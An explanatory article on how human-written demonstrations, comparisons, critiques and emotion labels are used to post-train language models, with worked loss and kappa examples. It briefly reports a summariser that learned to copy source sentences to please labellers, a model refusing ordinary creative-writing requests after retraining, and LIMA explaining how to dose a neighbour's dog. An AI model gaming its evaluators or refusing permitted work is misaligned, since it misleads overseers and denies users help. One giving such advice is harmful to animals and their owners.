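# Human examples and feedback in training language models on tasks that are hard to specify

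## Why some tasks are taught by example

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers build in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next *token*, a word or piece of a word, more accurately. During *post-training*, the developers adjust the parameters again so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and avoids harmful output. Post-training draws heavily on *labellers*, people paid to produce or judge training data. They write sample answers, rank the model's attempts, sort texts into categories and draw up scoring criteria. Their work matters most for tasks where no one has managed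 to write a definition of a good answer that a program could apply.

### What predicting text teaches

A model needs many kinds of knowledge to predict text accurately. Suppose a web page contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first line of a worked solution. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model can continue the page reliably only if it has learned the procedure for long multiplication. Continuing the record of a chess game likewise requires knowing the rules of chess. In a story the paper uses as an example, a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and a sensible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) makes the general point that predicting such a broad range of text requires modeling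 the many kinds of speakers who produce it.

Pretraining text comes from helpful experts, but also from cranks, spammers and teachers setting exercises, and pretraining does not single out any of them as the one to imitate. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable guess about how a web page would continue, since such lines do appear in lists, but it is useless as an answer.

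A larger and later model behaves in much the same way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from pretraining, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

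Pretrained models already contain much of what a helpful assistant needs, so post-training only has to indicate which behaviour the developers want. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that corresponds to the assistant character. When researchers pushed the matching pretrained-only models along this direction, the models began to describe themselves in the manner of helpful human types.

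### Two ways a goal can be hard to specify

Indicating it means supplying a signal, such as a verdict or a number, that separates better answers from worse ones. This can be difficult for two quite different reasons.

One reason to teach a task by example is that nobody can state the rule for doing it well. People can recognise a clean table, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, noted that it is unclear how to express "clean the table" or "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well on the function but isn't what people wanted. The same problem arises with text. Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues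 (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that people judged summaries optimised for ROUGE to be worse than summaries optimised for a learned prediction of human preferences.

The other reason is that answers can be hard or slow to check, even when the standard is clear. Everyone agrees that a building should stay up, but a column in the Straits Times, *How can we tell good AI from bad?* (2026), describes structural calculations that look fine until the first storm. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, separate answers that are too difficult for any person to judge from those that an expert could judge. In the second case, there are too few experts, or each judgement takes too long, to check the thousands of answers a model produces.

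A task's standard can be hard to state, and its result can be hard to check, but either difficulty can occur without the other. There is no written rule for whether a text message sounds hurt, yet a reader can tell in a second. A building may have a clear standard to meet but be hard to test against it. A research plan has both difficulties, because even specialists struggle to say in general what makes a plan good, and finding out whether a particular plan is good may take months of work.

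### Checkable tasks and the rest

Code and mathematics problems with known answers largely avoid both. A developer gives the model a programming problem that comes with a set of tests, has it produce many attempts, runs each attempt against the tests, and adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. No person has to read the attempts, so the cycle can repeat as often as the available computers allow. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name Lambert and his co-workers coined in autumn 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours spent pretraining its base model. Developers have since raised that share considerably.

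In a *checkable task* of this kind, nobody needs to know how to produce the answer, as long as a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026) reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that which work machines can take over now depends more on whether the result can be verified than on whether the task can be specified. Language models have therefore improved more at code and mathematics than at writing or consulting.

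Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, similarly see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a "growing chasm" between that and performance on open-ended tasks. Part of their evidence is an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. AI agents were given the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both. These reviewers knew that a machine had done the work and may have favoured their own approach. Two cases also cannot show that a gap is growing. That would take repeated measurements, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make. The result is still some evidence that a gap exists, which fits what Karpathy describes.

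### Four cases where a rule breaks

Most requests people bring to a language model are unlike programming tasks, which a test can check. Four invented examples show what happens when someone tries to write a test for such requests anyway.

A group of friends is arranging a day out, and one of them texts, "fine, go without me". A rule that treats "fine" as agreement will label the message as approval and miss the likely hurt. If the rule-writer adds an exception that labels agreement followed by self-exclusion as hurt, the rule will be wrong when the sender has flu and has spent the morning urging the others not to cancel. The meaning of the same words depends on the earlier messages and on what the friends know about each other.

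Prejudice raises a different problem, because writers can express it in polite words. A filter built on a list of slurs misses "He's very well-spoken for someone from that housing estate". A pattern that matches any compliment followed by "for someone from" catches that sentence, but it also catches the harmless "she's very tanned for someone from Aberdeen" and a resident of the estate who quotes the remark to complain about it. It still misses "I'm sure he'd be happier at a firm with more of his own sort".

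Suppose a tenant pastes in an email to their landlord about a broken boiler and types "make this better". A model following a rule to correct the grammar and shorten the text could well cut the sentence saying that the tenant has already reported the fault twice, which is the one sentence the tenant may need later. A more cautious rule would have the model ask a question whenever a request leaves something open, but nearly every request does, so the tenant would get questions instead of an email.

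The last case is translation. The Spanish sentence "Marta me dio calabazas" literally means "Marta gave me pumpkins", but it usually means that Marta turned down the speaker's romantic advance. A table of idioms can supply that meaning, but if Marta has a vegetable garden, the sentence may be literal, and if she is an examiner, it probably means that the speaker failed a test. Even after finding the right meaning, the translator has to choose between phrases such as "turned me down" and "gave me the brush-off", depending on how the speaker now feels about it.

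In all four, each fix to the rule leads to another exception, and the exceptions come from outside the sentence. Competent readers handle most of them quickly, though not always in the same way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) measured how often members of their own team agreed in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Team members picked the best of four texts, judging either which continuation of a passage was most positive or which summary was best. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on the continuations and 46% on the summaries. Human judgement is therefore a noisy standard, but it was still usable. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

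### Five kinds of human data

Developers collect that judgement in several forms, which differ in what labellers see and what they are asked to provide.

| Kind | What the labeller sees | What the labeller produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | An existing text | A category or score | "Hurt", for the text message |
| Demonstration | A prompt | A full answer for the model to imitate | A rewritten email to the landlord |
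| Comparison | A prompt and two or more model answers | A judgement that one answer is better | "Turned me down" over "gave me pumpkins" |
| Written critique | A prompt and a model answer | A comment on what is wrong and how to mend it | "You dropped the two earlier reports of the fault" |
| Rubric | A prompt, perhaps with background material | A list of weighted criteria for scoring any answer to it | Keeps the dates of earlier reports, 5 points; makes no threats, 3 points |

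Labels are the oldest of these in everyday machine learning. ImageNet, the collection of hand-labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li released in 2009, was built from many millions of small human judgements, according to the Straits Times column. A label is quick to give and suits questions with a short answer, such as which emotion a message conveys, but it cannot show a model how to write the email.

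A demonstration can teach a task that is hard to specify, but only if the labeller can produce a good one. Training on demonstrations amounts to imitation, and Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that it penalises an invented fact no differently from an unexpected synonym and pushes the model towards poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Comparing answers is easier for the labeller, who has to recognise the better answer but doesn't have to be able to write it. Ziegler and colleagues also found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, which is a reason to ask them to choose between answers instead.

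A comparison shows which output a person preferred but not why. Someone who prefers the second of two emails may have liked its tone or its length. A written critique gives the reason. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers collected written feedback on only 100 samples, had a model revise its summaries accordingly, and trained it on the revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones about half the time (51%, give or take five points), compared with 44% after training on the unrevised summaries. Ye and Benton report that an automatic grader held up much better when it learned from an expert's full comments than from the expert's scores alone. The expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person, so the finding applies to human critics only by analogy.

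To write a rubric, a labeller works out once what matters for a given prompt. A person or a program can then apply the rubric to any number of answers. This helps most when expert time is scarce.

### Examples in training and examples in a prompt

Training on demonstrations changes a model's parameters, while putting examples in a prompt does not, even though the demonstrations and examples may be word for word the same. An early way to get an assistant out of a pretrained model was to begin its input with sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. Marks and colleagues cite one case that used fourteen. The model is still predicting text, but the samples make a helpful reply the most likely continuation, and the effect is gone without them. After training on demonstrations, the behaviour persists even when the prompt contains no examples.

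Examples in the prompt help, but less than training does. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons to produce InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Ye and Benton found a similar pattern when they improved an automatic grader for short stories. Putting examples or a rubric in the grader's prompt gave the story-writing model up to 35% of the improvement that direct expert scoring would have given it, while fine-tuning the grader gave around 80% or more.

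### From simulated robots to language models

The method that turned comparisons into a training signal for language models came from robotics and games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which showed the better behaviour. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the agent. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which its trainers could recognise but hardly demonstrate. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. It worked well for continuing text, but their summariser learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A year later Stiennon and colleagues used larger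 models, trained their labellers more closely and collected some 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the resulting summaries to those the Reddit posters had written themselves. These projects trained models on one narrow task at a time, but in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the same steps to whatever OpenAI's customers had been asking for, from brainstorming to short stories, with a team of 40 contractors supplying the data. The result was InstructGPT. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and its announcement, which Lambert quotes, described the training as the same as InstructGPT's apart from slight differences in how the company collected the data.

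## How written demonstrations train a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on far less text. This text consists of answers that people wrote to show how an assistant should reply, rather than web pages.

### From a prompt to changed parameters

A labeller might receive a prompt in which a tenant has pasted an email about a broken boiler and typed "make this better". The labeller sees only the prompt and can't ask the tenant what "better" means, so they have to infer it. The tenant presumably wants the boiler mended, would like to stay on civil terms with the landlord, and may need a written record later. The labeller writes a full new email and keeps the mention of the two earlier reports of the fault.

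A reviewer then checks the answer against the guidelines, the labellers' written instructions. The reviewer sends it back because the words "for three weeks" appear nowhere in the tenant's draft. OpenAI's guidelines for judging InstructGPT's answers covered this kind of mistake. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a model asked for a polite reply to an email should not invent the detail that the user is free next weekend. Once the labeller has corrected the answer, the prompt and answer join the training set as one demonstration.

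A program splits the answer into tokens. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the labeller's words up to that point. The *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, depends on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens the labeller actually wrote. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

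Suppose the whole answer was "Please send someone", and the model gave its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.609 and 0.223, so the loss is about 2.53, or 0.84 per token. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "send" rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to 1.83.

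The nudge is strongest where the model gave the demonstrated token the lowest probability. A model gives each token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the upward push on the demonstrated token's score equals one minus its probability. In this example, the push is 0.8 for "send" and 0.2 for "someone". Since the probabilities at each position add up to 1, raising the probability of "send" takes probability away from other tokens, including "get" and "arrange", which could have begun an equally good request.

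### The people and answers behind InstructGPT

To collect data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labellers. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers' own flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers also wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many topics and cultural groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or groups they felt able to judge.

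The contractors worked from written guidelines, which the researchers kept revising, and asked questions in a shared chat room. They tried to infer what each prompt's author wanted and skipped prompts that were too unclear. When producing training data, they prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for its final evaluations.

The result was about 13,000 training prompts with answers, over 96% of them in English. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the prompts because few customers were yet sending GPT-3 plain instructions, and only 1,430 came from customers. There were fewer separate tasks than prompts, because many of the labellers' prompts began as one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers turned into multiple prompts by drawing different sets of those examples. Answers to the labellers' prompts were short, averaging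 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, roughly a sentence. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. Fine-tuning the largest model on this data took about 0.13% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

Developers often stop training when the loss begins to rise on held-out demonstrations, which the model has not trained on. Rising held-out loss is the usual sign of *overfitting*, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. InstructGPT's held-out loss began to rise after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes anyway, and human ratings of its answers improved.

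Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in *LIMA*. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss (about 2.3 in the three-token example), worsened on held-out text while the quality of the model's answers improved, so they chose the final version of the model by hand. This is probably because held-out loss measures the probability the model assigns to one person's exact wording. A model that strongly favours "Please arrange" scores badly against "Please send", though the landlord would hardly notice the difference.

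Training on the InstructGPT demonstrations also worked better than training on much larger collections of ready-made tasks. FLAN and T0 are compilations of public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction attached to each. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each compilation. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the demonstration-trained model about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%. One explanation is that public datasets tend to cover tasks a program can score. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public datasets also had less varied inputs. The test somewhat favoured the demonstration-trained model, because the prompts came from customers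 who were already using earlier models trained on demonstrations.

### What a thousand demonstrations can teach

Training on 13,000 answers can work better than training on a million task examples, and even fewer answers might be enough. Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a public task collection.

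Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments on a smaller model, with ChatGPT as the grader, using sixteen times as much data did not improve the score, but filtering the training answers for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale.

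None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns of live dialogue. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the model probably had most of the ability already.

With a thousand examples, LIMA used far fewer prompts than InstructGPT but about as much demonstrated text. LIMA's answers were long, especially the wikiHow articles, and by the paper's averages they total about 685,000 tokens. InstructGPT's demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, including those held out for validation.

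Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evaluation did not separate style from ability. They fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the mathematics-trained model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84% of the time and the mathematics-trained model less than 1%.

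Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining as the training set grew, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. Their employer, Scale AI, sells human data and has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can rerun the benchmarks. The more serious limitation is that mathematical answers can be checked, whereas nobody has a comparable score for tactful emails. It is therefore unknown whether tact also keeps improving after the format is right.

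Style and ability are also hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) examined which tokens change when a pretrained model acquires the shallow part of what post-training adds. Most of them organise the answer, such as an opening "To find" or a "Therefore" before the conclusion, and they cluster at the start. But an answer that opens with "To find" tends to continue step by step, which makes it more likely to be right, so learning the format also brings out some ability.

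Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the dispute by making the hypothesis measurable. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

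A program here may contain training examples, a prompt or a set of parameter changes, all compressed and counted in bits. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of the necessary information. For the largest model tested, Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy on GSM8K from under 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a photograph, reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score.

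On this account, LIMA and its critics were measuring different parts of the same curve. A short program is enough for good performance, but the last gains can require a much longer one. The account has two weaknesses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, which makes the hypothesis in this form very hard to refute. They also count the length of the finished program but not the data used to find it. Finding a compact set of parameter changes may take thousands of demonstrations, so a developer can't use a program's size in kilobytes to work out how many answers to commission.

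The smallest useful set of demonstrations so far comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They gave a one-billion-parameter model eight three-line demonstrations of how to lay out a sum, all with wrong arithmetic. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems. The model solved 69.3% of new problems within two attempts. Starting reinforcement learning from the plain pretrained model gave 35.0%, and starting from a model trained on thousands of correct worked solutions gave 60.7%. Eight demonstrations with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so some of these differences are probably chance. Still, the demonstrations with wrong arithmetic can only have taught the layout, and learning it made a large difference.

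### Where imitation falls short

That experiment had a program to check the answers, but most tasks given to labellers have no such program. On those tasks, much more of what the model learns comes from imitation, so the weaknesses of imitation matter more.

Each prompt in a demonstration set usually comes with one answer, even though a request for an email to a landlord, for example, could have hundreds of good answers. The loss counts every departure from the labeller's version as the same kind of error, even a harmless synonym. With enough varied demonstrations, the labellers' incidental word choices partly cancel out. But if every labeller opens by restating the request, the model learns that habit too, because the loss doesn't distinguish it from the substance of a good answer.

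Models copy mistakes in the same way. Misra and colleagues took correct worked solutions, introduced errors such as multiplying where the solution should divide, and carried each error through to the end. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from none to all, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60% in every case, but only because a program could check the answers.

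Where no such program exists, developers can try to estimate how reliable each labeller is. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) does this during training for labels, which train a model through the same loss as written demonstrations but with a single token as the answer. The method assumes that each labeller gives the model's best prediction some of the time and guesses at random otherwise. On three collections of real crowd labels, it gained 2.9 points on average over the best alternative, such as a majority vote. The researchers had deliberately filled the pools with the most and least accurate workers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary team. The method also needs a fixed list of labels, because it relies on the probability of a random guess, which is one in three for three categories but has no equivalent for free text such as an email.

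Demonstrations also contain no bad answers. A wrong word becomes less probable only as a side effect of the right word becoming more probable, and the loss does not account for some wrong words being worse than others. During training, the model always continues the labeller's text, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes, and no demonstration shows it how to recover from them.

LIMA's training set included 13 demonstrations of refusing a harmful request wholly or in part, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the harm was implicit. When a user asked for something to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Comparisons partly address this weakness because labellers judge the model's own attempts, including the bad ones.

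### Facts the model does not have

An accurate demonstration can still teach a model a bad habit. Suppose a labeller looks up a minor composer and writes a paragraph that includes her birthplace and dates. If the model didn't learn these facts in pretraining, the loss still rewards it for stating them. The model can reduce the loss by memorising the facts about this composer, or by becoming more likely to give a plausible birthplace for anyone. John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, and several other researchers conjectured that fine-tuning on such demonstrations teaches models to make things up.

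Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of this conjecture on PaLM 2, a Google model. They counted a fact as known if the pretrained model gave it correctly at least once in many attempts, and then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, before the model had learned many of the unknown facts, those facts did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy on other questions fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When every training fact was unknown, the model's accuracy on facts it had reliably given before fine-tuning dropped from 96% at the early stopping point to 56% at the end of training.

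This seems to conflict with InstructGPT's results, where people preferred the model trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Longer training may improve the form of answers while making them less accurate on facts that labellers don't check, though neither team tested that.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar loss of about 15 points in smaller open models and tested possible causes. They taught a model invented facts about places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and separately about places named by random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If fine-tuning causes the loss by teaching a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer, both kinds of facts should cause it. The city-like names made the model forget facts about real cities, and it forgot more as the number of these names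 grew. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This points to interference, in which new facts disturb stored ones that the model represents in similar ways.

Kaplan and colleagues cut the damage to about 2 points by adding a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions drifted from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned the new facts nearly as well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, mixing a small number of known facts into the later stages of training.

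However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly. The conjecture about guessing also covers questions the model could never answer, and Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for that part in *Stick to What You Know*. They split 3,468 answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, into single claims and tested a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on each factual claim. The model could not consistently recall about a fifth of the factual claims, though a larger model would presumably have recalled more.

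They then built training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals but different shares of known claims. After training on known claims only, the model declined 214 of 500 requests for a short biography, and evidence supported 52% of the claims in the biographies it did write. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, it declined 13 requests, and 40% of its claims were supported. With only unknown claims, it declined 4, and 39% were supported. Replacing half the known claims with unknown ones therefore removed nearly all the benefit. Since the number of refusals in training was the same, the difference in how often the models declined must come from the facts in the other answers.

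Becker and colleagues' full method improves accuracy but reduces coverage. It rewrites each demonstration to keep only what the model can recall, and substitutes a refusal when too little is left. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection, it raised the supported share of claims in biographies from 36% to 56% but cut the number of supported claims from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the model with ordinary fine-tuning had made things up. But the retrained model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

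## Labelling emotion in text

Some tasks need only a one-word answer, such as the label "annoyance" for the message "fine, go without me". Checking that label is harder than giving it, because the labeller could be answering any of three questions.

### Felt, expressed and perceived

Suppose again that the sender has flu and doesn't want the friends to cancel their day out. The sender feels disappointed, but the message expresses approval, since its purpose is to tell the others to go. Most strangers who see only these four words will perceive annoyance. All three labels are correct, depending on whether the question is what the sender felt, what the text expresses or what a typical reader perceives.

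Which emotion a label should record depends on the product. A support chatbot that decides whether to offer comfort needs labels for what the user feels. A translation program needs labels for the emotion the writer meant to convey. A writing assistant that warns people how a message will come across needs labels for the emotion a reader would perceive, even if the reader would be wrong about the sender.

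Only the sender can report what they felt, though friends who have seen the earlier messages can often work out what the sender meant. Strangers can report what emotion they perceive in the text, but several are needed because one reader may not be typical. Strangers are also the easiest people to hire. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) notes that most research on emotion in text relies on outside readers.

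### Building GoEmotions

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built the best-known collection of such labels, *GoEmotions*, at Google from 58,009 English Reddit comments. Earlier datasets mostly used about six basic emotions, of which only joy was clearly positive. The researchers drew up a longer list from the psychology literature and a pilot in which labellers could suggest additions, and settled on 27 emotions plus "neutral".

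Most Reddit comments express a few common emotions, so the team trained a small model on 2,200 labelled comments and used its predictions to remove some comments from the most common categories. They also removed comments that were offensive, shorter than 3 tokens or longer than 30.

The 82 labellers were native English speakers in India. They saw each comment without knowing who wrote it or which forum it came from. Their instructions were to pick the emotions "expressed by the writer", to choose only those they were reasonably confident about, and to choose "neutral" if they were unsure that the comment expressed any. "Neutral" therefore covers both calm comments and puzzling ones. Because the labellers were strangers judging from a few words, the labels record the emotions they perceived, which may not be the ones the writer expressed.

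Three labellers judged each comment, and two more judged it if no two of the first three shared a label. At least two labellers agreed on a label for 94% of comments, and at least three agreed for 31%. The 94% somewhat overstates agreement, because the extra labellers made a match more likely on comments where the first three had none.

Labellers agreed most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least on grief and nervousness. Rarity explains only part of this, since they agreed fairly well on fear, which is uncommon, and poorly on annoyance, which is common. Rarity also affects what a model can learn. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which uses the dataset, reports that among training comments with a single label, 12,823 are neutral and only 39 express grief.

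### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement can mislead because labellers sometimes match by luck. Suppose two labellers, A and B, each decide whether 100 comments express annoyance:

| | B: annoyance | B: no annoyance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: annoyance | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: no annoyance | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments. But each of them says "annoyance" 20% of the time, so if both handed out their labels at random, they would both say it on 4% of comments (0.2 × 0.2) and both say no on 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the labellers actually filled:

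$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most for rare emotions. Suppose instead that both labellers said no to 80 comments and each labelled a different 10 as "annoyance". They would still agree 80% of the time, despite never applying the label to the same comment. Chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa would be about −0.11.

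*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two labellers. Weighted versions of kappa, for ratings on a scale, count close ratings as partial agreement. Because the number of labellers varied in GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues mainly measured the correlation between each labeller's judgements and the average of the others'. Their kappa values followed a similar pattern.

None of these statistics measure whether the labellers were right about what the writer felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared labels from the people who wrote customer-service messages with labels from three outsiders. Of the messages that either side labelled as showing gratitude, 56% got that label only from the outsiders. For desire, the figure was 91%. The outsiders may have relied on words such as "thank you" and "want", but a customer can type "thank you" out of politeness without feeling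 grateful. The high agreement on gratitude in GoEmotions may also be partly due to how easy such words are to spot.

### Asking the authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared outsiders' emotion labels with authors' own. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States supplied 729 of their recent posts. For each post, the author ticked every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed it expressed. The paper describes these labels as a record of authors' private states, but they record what authors meant to express, which may differ from what they felt.

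Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots. The researchers combined the labels within each group by majority vote.

Li and colleagues scored the results by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of an outsider's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the outsider found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. One author posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and chose love, excitement and optimism. An outsider who chose love and joy would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.4. Li and colleagues calculated these scores for each emotion across all the posts and then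 averaged them over the emotions, so grief counted as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from the author's demographic group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People from other groups | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Agreement with the authors was low throughout, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Annotators who shared the author's background did only slightly better. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely improved their labels.

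The models outperformed people only in recall. They found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while people found less than a third, but a model's label was no more likely to be right than one from someone in the author's group. Majority voting may explain part of the difference, because it discards any emotion that only one labeller noticed. The models agreed with each other more than people did, so they probably lost fewer labels this way. On grief, sadness and curiosity, labellers from the author's own group matched or beat the models. Neither people nor models did well on realisation, relief or neutral.

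Outsiders had little trouble with posts that used explicit wording, such as "happy" or "thank you", but they did badly on posts with few verbal cues, like the one about the dove, and on Reddit replies shown without the rest of the conversation. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. A few of those authors may have labelled carelessly, and Li and colleagues kept some doubtful labels because no one else could verify them.

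### Where the information gets lost

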